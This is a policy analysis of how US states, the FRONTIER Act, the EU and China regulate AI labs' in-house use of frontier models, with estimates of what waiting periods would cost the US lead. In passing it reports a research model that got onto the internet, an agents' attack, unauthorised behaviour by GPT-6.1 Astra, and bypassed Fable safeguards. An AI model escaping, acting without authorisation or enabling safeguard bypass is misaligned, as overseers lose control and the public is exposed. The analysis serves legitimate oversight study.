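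The two laws differ in how easily a company could avoid them by moving. New York's covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a model that a company trained and used only in Texas and never released. California's defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, regardless of where, so renting a data centre abroad would not take a company outside the definition. The text does not settle whether the Constitution would allow California to enforce the law against conduct wholly outside the state.

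California's definition also applies regardless of nationality, so in principle it includes Chinese companies, but the threshold is high. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, based on the figures in its technical report. That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Later models are larger, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

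### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so any delay it caused would be the companies' own choice.

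The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would be binding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds tiers based on revenue and AI spending. A large developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Because the tiers count spending as well as revenue, a laboratory with few customers can still qualify, which suits a rule on in-house work.

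Large developers would have to publish a framework covering their decisions to use models internally, and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks of in-house use every three months. They would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not it injured anyone. The OpenAI agents' attack would be much more likely to qualify as a reportable incident under these rules than under California's. Each large developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework.

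Very large developers would face a more thorough review by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, a harder question than whether it had kept its promises. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. The bill explicitly applies these requirements to in-house use. The verifiers resemble embedded evaluators, although they need not be permanently based at the company.

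The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a developer's in-house use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days, and the secretary could issue it without warning if the danger seemed too urgent to wait. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. The secretary would bear the burden of proof. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding.

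One provisional order followed by one final order could therefore stop in-house use for 135 days, compared with 60 to 90 days for Amodei's waiting period. But an emergency order would apply only to a model the secretary thought dangerous, while the waiting period would be routine.

How often that might happen depends on the bill's awkward definition of an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have ways of acting earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill may already allow earlier action than Fathom assumes. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, these definitions would let the secretary act on a risk that exists now, even if the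 disaster were years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly, but until one did, a cautious developer would have to plan for the broader reading. Objectors have a fair complaint about that.

Under the bill, an emergency order would also bind a developer's affiliates and successors, and would extend to later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs. A company could not escape the order by moving the weights to a foreign subsidiary, at least while it kept people and property in the United States. Deliberate violations would carry up to ten years in prison.

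The procedure would also benefit developers, because it would become the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. No such procedure governed the directive that the government sent to Anthropic in June 2026. A company might prefer a power with deadlines, written reasons and a route to court over one with unclear limits.

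The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this provision targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which it calls closely related. Representative Erin Houchin, who co-sponsored the longer draft from which the bill came, argued in its favour that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A single federal rule would address her complaint about duplication without removing oversight.

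The July text may not survive. In September the bill was still waiting for a hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Companies could then face both a federal rule and stricter state rules, which weakens Houchin's argument for the bill and gives some support to those who expect light rules to tighten.

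### Europe's research exemptions

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares European and American rules as of January 2026. It is not obvious whether the EU's AI Act covers in-house use. For general-purpose models, its scope clause mentions only placing a model on the market. For AI systems, which combine a model with the tools and interfaces around it, the Act also applies when a company puts one into service for its "own use". Recital 97 links the rules for models and systems by treating a model as on the market once its provider has built it into a system in service.

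Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most models doing real work inside a company in the EU, since such models nearly always have tools and connections. Their reading is plausible, but a recital creates no duty by itself, though it helps courts interpret a law.

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems made and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think neither would protect a company that used AI to speed up work on its commercial models, because that work is aimed at a product. A company could reply that a system that only designs and runs machine-learning experiments has scientific research as its sole purpose. The dispute matters because using AI to speed up AI development is the kind of in-house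 use that worries people most.

The Act's own-use rule also covers only systems put into service in the EU, so an American company's use of a model in San Francisco would not trigger it. European law reaches that company mainly when it sells the model in Europe. The code of practice then places mild demands on signatories' in-house work. They commit to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, and to report serious incidents.

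Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, impose fines, and require companies to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. None of these powers clearly lets it stop a company from using a model that the company has never offered in Europe. A developer could keep its in-house research away from European regulators largely by doing it elsewhere.

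### How in-house use can escape the rules

Kwon and Casper find three gaps that recur in the European and American rules. One, which they call scope ambiguity, is that the laws do not make clear when in-house use triggers a duty. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. The term could refer to the number of employees using a model, the hours it runs or how far the company relies on its work. A developer could reasonably describe the first month of AI-assisted research as testing.

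The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has a more basic version of this problem. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but the sanction that Kwon and Casper examine is a ban on releasing the model, which would not hurt a company that kept its model in-house.

Another gap is that companies assess models at fixed times, but the models keep changing. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it on its own code and give it new tools in February. By March the model might be able to do things the assessment didn't cover. California requires quarterly summaries but lets each company set its own test for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The European code ties reassessment to events such as access to more tools, but the company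 again judges whether a change is large enough. A long series of small changes might therefore never trigger a review.

The last gap is that regulators know little about models before release. Only the company's staff can notice when something goes wrong with an unreleased model, without the users, reviewers and competitors who would spot problems in a released product. California and New York receive summaries but cannot check them against the underlying tests. European regulators get a detailed report on a model when it goes on the market, but before that they mostly see a general description of the company's procedures, along with any serious incidents. Officials in New York learn from the state's registration rule which companies to watch, but not what models those companies are running.

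Kwon and Casper wrote before New York finished amending its law, and the state's new office could define some of the missing terms. The FRONTIER Act's outside verifiers would see the records behind each summary, which would narrow the gap in what regulators know. But the Act is almost as vague as the state laws about when in-house use begins.

All three gaps make the current rules easier to obey. A company that decides for itself when a duty begins is unlikely to lose much research time to it, so the competitive-disadvantage objection is weak against the laws now in effect. The gaps also leave the public less protected, but closing them would put some burden on companies. Kwon and Casper say that extending existing safety duties to in-house use is not about creating new compliance burdens. That is too optimistic, because a company that must complete its safety work before April rather than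 July loses some freedom to experiment. They acknowledge elsewhere that a badly placed boundary could discourage useful research, and that continuous oversight becomes more burdensome as it becomes more intensive.

One of their suggestions is to apply duties once the total computing power a model has used in operation passes a threshold. A regulator could verify this more easily than a company's claim that it was only testing. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, since a model might use far less of it designing a better training method than harmlessly sorting data.

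### China's exemption for unreleased models

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 2 applies them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model, use it to develop the next one and keep it in-house for a year without coming under these measures. This exemption is broader and clearer than any in California or EU law.

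The strict requirements begin with public release. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews chatbots before they launch, and the delay to Baidu's ERNIE that Abiri mentions happened at this stage. By the end of March 2025 the agency had registered 346 generative AI services. Regulators can also ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and they can suspend a service.

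Much of this review is political. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers should test for, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The list also includes discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. These tests take real work and some of them protect users, but they do not check whether a model might deceive the engineers who are using it to build another model.

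China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, in force since December 2023, regulate research more directly. Institutions that work on AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including someone from outside the institution, and normally decides within 30 days of accepting an application. It can reject a project or suspend one already under way.

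Some projects also need a second review by experts whom a local authority or ministry approves or organises, which normally takes up to another 30 days. These include AI models capable of mobilising public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health. Projects that already need government approval with ethical conditions can skip the second review. Two consecutive reviews could take about as long as the shortest wait Amodei proposes, but they happen before the research starts and are not repeated each time a company finishes a new model.

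It is unclear how much of this applies to a model that writes code for its successor, since such a model is not obviously a tool for influencing opinion and does not make decisions in a hospital or a vehicle. In August 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft ethics measures specifically for AI. Under the draft, reviewers would consider whether a system was controllable, transparent and fair. Controllability is close to the concern behind American proposals on in-house use. But the draft kept the institution's own committee central to the process, and that committee answers to an employer that wants the project to go ahead.

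Other Chinese rules govern who may own or receive the technology. China's list of restricted exports has included certain AI technologies since 2020, and companies need a licence to transfer them abroad. Since 2021 the government has also been able to review foreign investments in important technologies on security grounds. Chinese officials had rules like these in mind when they examined Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus. These controls make it harder for a Chinese developer to move its research abroad, but they do not limit what it does with a model in China.

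Economic policy can still slow a laboratory. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. An instruction like that may delay a developer's research more than an ethics committee would, but its purpose was to favour Chinese chipmakers, and it didn't make any models safer. That purpose matters a great deal to defenders of oversight who hope China will share the burden of safety, but it is irrelevant to the competitive-disadvantage objection, because a rival short of chips is slower whatever the reason.

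### Is China unregulated, or stricter?

People who say China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States are right about public releases. A Chinese company must satisfy a regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public, while an American company in the same position needs only to publish a report. Objectors to American rules often describe China as racing without restraint, but that description is wrong for products released to the public.

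The Chinese measures with the strongest enforcement exempt in-house use, and China's ethics rules cover it only in part. China has no equivalent of the quarterly summary of catastrophic risk from in-house use that California requires of large developers, and no law like the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside verifiers in a developer's offices. But China's ethics rules can require a committee to approve some projects before research begins, which no American law does.

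For light oversight, then, the legal difference between the two countries is small. If China adopted nothing further, an American developer would have to file a few more reports a year than a Chinese one. An American law with a 90-day waiting period would create a real difference, because no Chinese rule imposes a wait. The second premise of the competitive-disadvantage objection would then hold as far as the written rules go.

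China's written rules are an incomplete guide to what companies can do there, because the government can halt their plans at short notice. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. Officials alarmed by a laboratory's in-house research could act without waiting for a new AI law. They might also overlook a missing ethics review at a company they regarded as a national champion. This discretion makes China's future restraint hard for others to predict or rely on.

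Chinese ethics committees do not routinely publish their decisions on companies' internal projects, so nobody abroad can tell how often they reject one, or whether engineers start work before the committee meets. Informal instructions from officials may leave no public record. If a Chinese developer paused its in-house use of a new model, no filing would show a foreign government that it had done so.

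California makes a little more information public. Anyone can read a developer's published framework and compare it with the previous version, but the quarterly summaries and the reports of individual incidents stay confidential. The state's first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, will anonymise and combine the details. A reader in Beijing can therefore learn what Anthropic or OpenAI has promised to do before using a model extensively in-house, but not whether the company kept that promise.

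## Estimates of what a rule would cost the US lead over China

How much of its lead the United States would lose under a waiting period or similar rule depends on how long the lead is, how much Chinese progress comes from following American developers, and how much research time the rule takes away.

### How far behind China is

To measure the lead, researchers usually take a Chinese model's test score and find when an American model first matched it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has an index that combines many tests into one number. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on this index. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8, so the Chinese model was about seven and a half months behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

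Single comparisons are imprecise. Epoch gives an uncertainty range of 141.0 to 147.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2's score. The best American score rose by about 28 points between March 2023 and November 2025, or nearly 0.9 points a month, so that range covers about seven months of progress. Averaging over many models reduces the error, but a difference of a month or two between published estimates still means little.

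The size of the lag also depends on when models are released. If a Chinese developer matches in June what an American one released in January, it is five months behind at that point. If no better Chinese model appears until October, the lag grows to nine months by then, even though nobody has slowed down.

Estimates from 2026 range from about three months to nine:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed it holding steady.
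- The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV reports.
- Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives three to six months as the usual view among researchers.
- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, suggests that the gap could reach nine months as American restrictions tighten.

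Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months. This gap is easy to mistake for the US lead over China because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but it compares models by how developers release them, not by country.

Some popular figures make the lead look far smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). The figure comes from Arena, the voting website from which Abiri took his numbers. The best American model scored 1,503 there and the best Chinese one 1,464, and the 2.7% seems to be the 39-point difference divided by the lower score. But the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any model. On the usual reading of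 such scores, a 39-point difference means that users prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. A company can learn something about its products from that rate, but the rate can't be converted into months of research.

All these estimates date models by their public release, which probably makes the lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued in December 2026 that Chinese developers tend to release their models quickly, and added two months, a figure based on the writer's own judgement, to Epoch's seven-month estimate to allow for the difference. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told Time that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't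 have". This applies especially to in-house use, because the unreleased models are the ones being used for research.

### How much of China's progress depends on American models

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow. The best-known attempt to put a number on this comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* both describe the calculation:

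1. The top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months for China.

This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the lead that Epoch and others observe.

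Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, the implied lead of 13 months before distillation works out to 3.25 months per doubling. Distillation is then worth two doublings, which agrees with 80,000 Hours' remark that it is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The implied lead before distillation is not very sensitive to the ratio. It would be 9.75 months if the Americans had eight times as much computing power, and 16.25 months if they had 32 times as much.

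The first step is the most solid, and it is consistent with Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The last step is the weakest because, according to ChinaTalk, IFP based it on scarce evidence, such as experiments in which DeepSeek trained other models on the outputs of its R1 model. In one experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, but this result doesn't show how many months a whole industry would gain.

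The calculated lead would match the observed one just as well if distillation had shortened the lead by three months and something else, such as more efficient use of chips, had shortened it by another three and a half, so the match doesn't confirm the calculation. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers are more efficient overall, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so find more improvements.

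Hindustan Times reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which is about what IFP finds. According to ChinaTalk, drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. A developer a few months behind can also buy training data and practice tasks for its models at a fraction of what the leaders paid, read about methods that have already worked, and occasionally steal secrets.

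Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that people overrate distillation. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses the technique. He says developers mostly use the copied data to give a model a start, and the big gains come later, from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chinese companies could also hire experts at home to write similar data, but they prefer distillation because it is cheaper and easier. If he is right, an American slowdown would make Chinese progress more expensive without slowing it much.

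### What happens when the leader slows down

ChinaTalk combines these estimates to ask what an American slowdown would do to the lead, and considers two ways in which it might happen.

One option is to restrict what developers may put into their research, for example by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Part of the reason is that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before, so losing a large share of computing power delays developers less than one might think. By IFP's conversion, halving American computing power would set the United States back 3.25 months. But if distillation still won back 6.5 months for China, that delay would halve the US lead, from 6.5 months to 3.25.

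The other is to let developers build as fast as they like but make them wait longer to release new models. Suppose drafting saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, while American research continues in-house. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably remain and might widen. The American companies would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

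ChinaTalk argues that its overall conclusion strengthens the case that the United States could regulate alone, without an agreement with China. A rule on in-house use alone, however, counts as a restriction on research, because it slows the work that advances the American frontier, whereas a release delay slows only what reaches the public. Drafting is therefore a much weaker defense of such a rule. Chinese developers would also be delayed, because American models would reach them later, but only in the part of their progress that depends on those models. If they lost half a day for every day that American research slipped, a rule that delayed American developers by 25 days a year would shorten the lead by 12 or 13 days a year. The one-half is an illustrative assumption, and on Beren's view it would be too high.

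A waiting period for research could let a developer in Beijing use a new American model for AI research while the company that made it could not. Amodei's proposal wouldn't in itself stop the company from selling the model during the wait, and ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through proxies abroad. Legislators could prevent this by delaying release until the wait ended, and ChinaTalk says the two kinds of measure can be combined. But that would be more restrictive than a rule on in-house use alone.

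Amodei's plan also includes action against distillation, and the more that action succeeds, the weaker the reply from drafting becomes. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways round. If such measures worked completely, IFP's figures imply that the US would lead by about 13 months, but its rival's speed would no longer depend on American models. Some Chinese companies may be choosing to become independent anyway. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks a company that copies will find it hard to overtake, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Defenders of regulation can reasonably point to a long lead over an independent rival or a shorter lead over a dependent one, but they can't claim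 the full benefit of both.

### The cost of a waiting period

A waiting period costs a developer only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. Suppose the wait lasts w days and the new model would make research u times as fast as the previous one does. The work done during the wait would have taken only w/u days with the new model, so the loss is

w − w/u = w(1 − 1/u) days.

If the wait is 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, and u is 1.2, meaning the new model speeds up research by 20%, the loss is 75 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 12.5 days for each generation of models. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the loss is 37.5 days. The loss can never exceed the wait, however much the new model speeds up research.

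The table compares this with the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted. It assumes two generations a year and a lead of seven months, or 213 days.

| Wait | Speedup (u) | Lost per generation | Lost per year | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.2 | 2.3 days | 4.7 days | 2% |
| 14 days | 2 | 7 days | 14 days | 7% |
| 75 days | 1.2 | 12.5 days | 25 days | 12% |
| 75 days | 2 | 37.5 days | 75 days | 35% |

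The estimate depends heavily on the speedup, u. If Chinese developers never slowed down, a 75-day wait would use up a seven-month lead in about eight and a half years at a speedup of 1.2, and in just under three years at a speedup of 2. The 14-day wait would take 15 years even at a speedup of 2.

The real loss could be smaller, because a developer can use the wait for work that doesn't need the new model, such as the safety research that Amodei's proposal exempts or a long training run it has already designed. The loss could also be larger if an agency extended the wait.

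The assumption of two generations a year could also be wrong. Anthropic finished a new model roughly every six weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026. If each model had started a 75-day wait, the waits would have overlapped, and the company's researchers would always have been working with a model at least 75 days old. If the newest model were consistently 1.2 times as useful for research as the one they could use, the loss would be a sixth of the year, or 61 days, instead of 25. Amodei would apply the wait only to "significantly" more capable models, so a regulator's definition of that word could matter more to a developer than whether the wait was 60 days or 90.

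### How much a new model speeds up research

Nobody has published a direct measurement of u. The best available guide is METR's 11-week review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to the central estimate, quoted in the Indian Express, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

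That speedup does not measure u and is probably well above it. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace before October 2025, when its researchers were using much weaker models. A waiting period would only send them back to the model before the newest one. The speedup also has causes other than AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the speedup and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

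These figures allow a rough estimate of u. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it by a factor of about 1.7. That could come from two new models that each sped up research by a factor of 1.3, or three that each sped it up by a factor of 1.2. A 75-day wait would then set research back 17 days per generation in the first case and 12.5 in the second. Even if a single model had produced METR's full factor of 1.9, the wait would have set research back 36 days, or 48 days at the top of the confidence interval.

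The estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, as Lorica notes. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

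Staff surveys suggest a higher u. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, this would mean a u of 2 between two models only months apart. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR took these numbers from informal polls and interviews. The reported gains also don't translate directly into research progress. When staff reported a twelvefold gain, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

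METR's figure limits how much of its lead the US would have lost to a wait in the past year, but a future model could bring a bigger jump. Recent forecasts have been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. It would be pessimistic, but not absurd, for an objector to assume a u of 2 for the models of 2027.

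### When a small loss could be decisive

The relevant lead might also be shorter than the seven-month average. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones. A joint assessment by the American and British governments put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the lead were four months, the low end of the British estimate for cyber tasks, losing 75 days a year would erase 61% of it in the first year, and losing 25 days would erase 20%.

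Many people who oppose slowing down think the US lead matters most right now. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on national security, worries that Chinese developers are locking in gains from American models just as AI begins to speed up research. It notes that MiniMax already claims one of its models helped in its own training. If AI speeds up its own development, a developer that reaches that point slightly earlier might stay ahead permanently.

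A hypothetical example shows how compounding changes the effect of a waiting period. Suppose an American developer finishes model 1 on day 0. Each later model takes 180 days of work at the research speed before model 1, and each new model allows research at twice the speed its predecessor did. A Chinese rival follows the same path 213 days later, with no waiting period. The table gives the day on which each developer finishes each model.

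| Model | American, no wait | American, 14-day wait | American, 75-day wait | Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 97 | 128 | 303 |
| 3 | 135 | 149 | 210 | 348 |
| 4 | 158 | 179 | 255 | 371 |

Under the 75-day wait, the American developer finishes model 4 about 97 days late, and its lead shrinks from 213 days to 116. No single generation adds more than 37.5 days of delay, as the formula predicts, but three generations now fit into a few months. The developer also loses more capability per day of delay. On day 158, a developer without a wait has model 4, while one with a 75-day wait has only model 2 and can't use it for research yet. If the doublings continued indefinitely, the Chinese rival would overtake the developer with the 75-day wait at about day 393. The 14-day wait delays model 4 by only 21 days.

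No company can double its research speed forever, because experiments need chips and chips take time to make. The example also assumes that the Chinese company benefits as much from each model as the American one does. That assumption favors the Chinese company, since a company with less computing power can run fewer copies of a model and test fewer of the ideas the model produces.

The best testimony on this point comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors in remarks leaked in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, but that Huawei could supply only 16,000, or 8%. Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips in the year for all Chinese AI companies, so one such model would take more than a quarter of them. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "currently basically unsolvable", according to Transformer's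 *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. An executive raising money has some reason to blame his suppliers for slow progress, but Liang's account agrees with IFP's estimate of the gap in computing power. Transformer also reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total.

Liang was talking about Chinese chips, but Chinese developers also use American ones. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that were just under the export rules' limits, and one smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. Using IFP's conversion, a leak large enough to double China's computing power would shorten the US lead by 3.25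 months, or about 99 days. A year of 75-day waits would shorten it by less than that, even at a speedup of 2. Preventing such a leak would therefore protect the lead more than rejecting the wait would.

The controls appear to be getting tighter. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips since the US Commerce Department restricted renting them in Asia. But objectors can fairly say that a domestic law would bind American developers from the day it took effect, while the controls on China depend on continuous enforcement.

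China could also make better use of the chips it has. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, points out that a country's total computing power matters less than how much of it a single project can use. Both countries' computing power is divided among several competing companies. If Beijing pooled its companies' chips in one national project, that project would have several times as much computing power as any Chinese developer has now. By IFP's conversion, a fourfold increase would be equal to 6.5 months of progress, about the size of the current American lead.

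## What happened when US developers were slowed in 2026

Those estimates depend on assumptions about how much research a rule would stop. In 2026 some research and releases did stop, usually because OpenAI or Anthropic decided to stop them, and once because the US government ordered it.

In the table, "pretraining" is the long, expensive early stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. "Reinforcement learning" comes later and rewards the model for good results on practice tasks. "Astra" is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September.

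| When | Company | What stopped | For how long | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Four months | Anthropic | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| From 12 June | Anthropic | Foreign nationals' use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including by staff | Under three weeks for Fable; longer for Mythos | US Commerce Department | Fable's safeguards could be bypassed |
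| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks | OpenAI | July attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August; start undisclosed | OpenAI | Same |
| August | OpenAI | In-house work on Astra without the new safeguards | Undisclosed | OpenAI | Same |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and in-house use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI | A research model got onto the internet |
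| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | OpenAI | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | Full in-house rollout of a frontier model | Undisclosed | Anthropic | Safety and security |
| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Anthropic | Misuse |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Security of weights; alignment |
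| From 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Anthropic | To slow self-improvement |

The longest delay of known length was the four-month delay to the release of Mythos. Amodei cited it in October when he defended Anthropic's conduct, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Tech Trenches quotes him as writing that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. A delayed release also doesn't necessarily slow research, so the Mythos delay is poor evidence about rules on in-house use.

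### The June directive

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos and Fable for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, according to Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026). Fable was the version Anthropic considered safe for the public, while only selected organisations could use Mythos. The government had learned that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and reach Mythos's more dangerous abilities. Amazon had reported the weakness, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

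Business Standard called the order "completely unimplementable" because many of the people working on the models at Anthropic were not US citizens. In its view, the order amounted to telling the company to switch off its latest product. Prospect says the government dropped the restrictions in less than three weeks, but according to Business Standard, the government lifted them only for Fable, while Mythos stayed restricted to approved partners.

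Of the 2026 interruptions, this one most resembles blocking power, and it reached in-house use. But neither publication reports how many employees lost access or what research they had to interrupt, so nobody can tell from them how much progress was lost. The interruption also sorted people by nationality, which no proposal for overseeing in-house use would do. A foreign researcher whom the government locks out of her own project has a good reason to look for a job in another country, and she would have much less reason to leave if everyone at the company faced the same waiting period.

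Prospect argues that China gained in a different way, because governments that saw Washington cut off access would want their own AI and could build it on free Chinese models. American companies would lose customers, which matters, but that would not speed up research in China. China may also make its models less freely available. Business Standard reports that China's commerce ministry called in large technology companies to discuss limits on their best models, including export bans.

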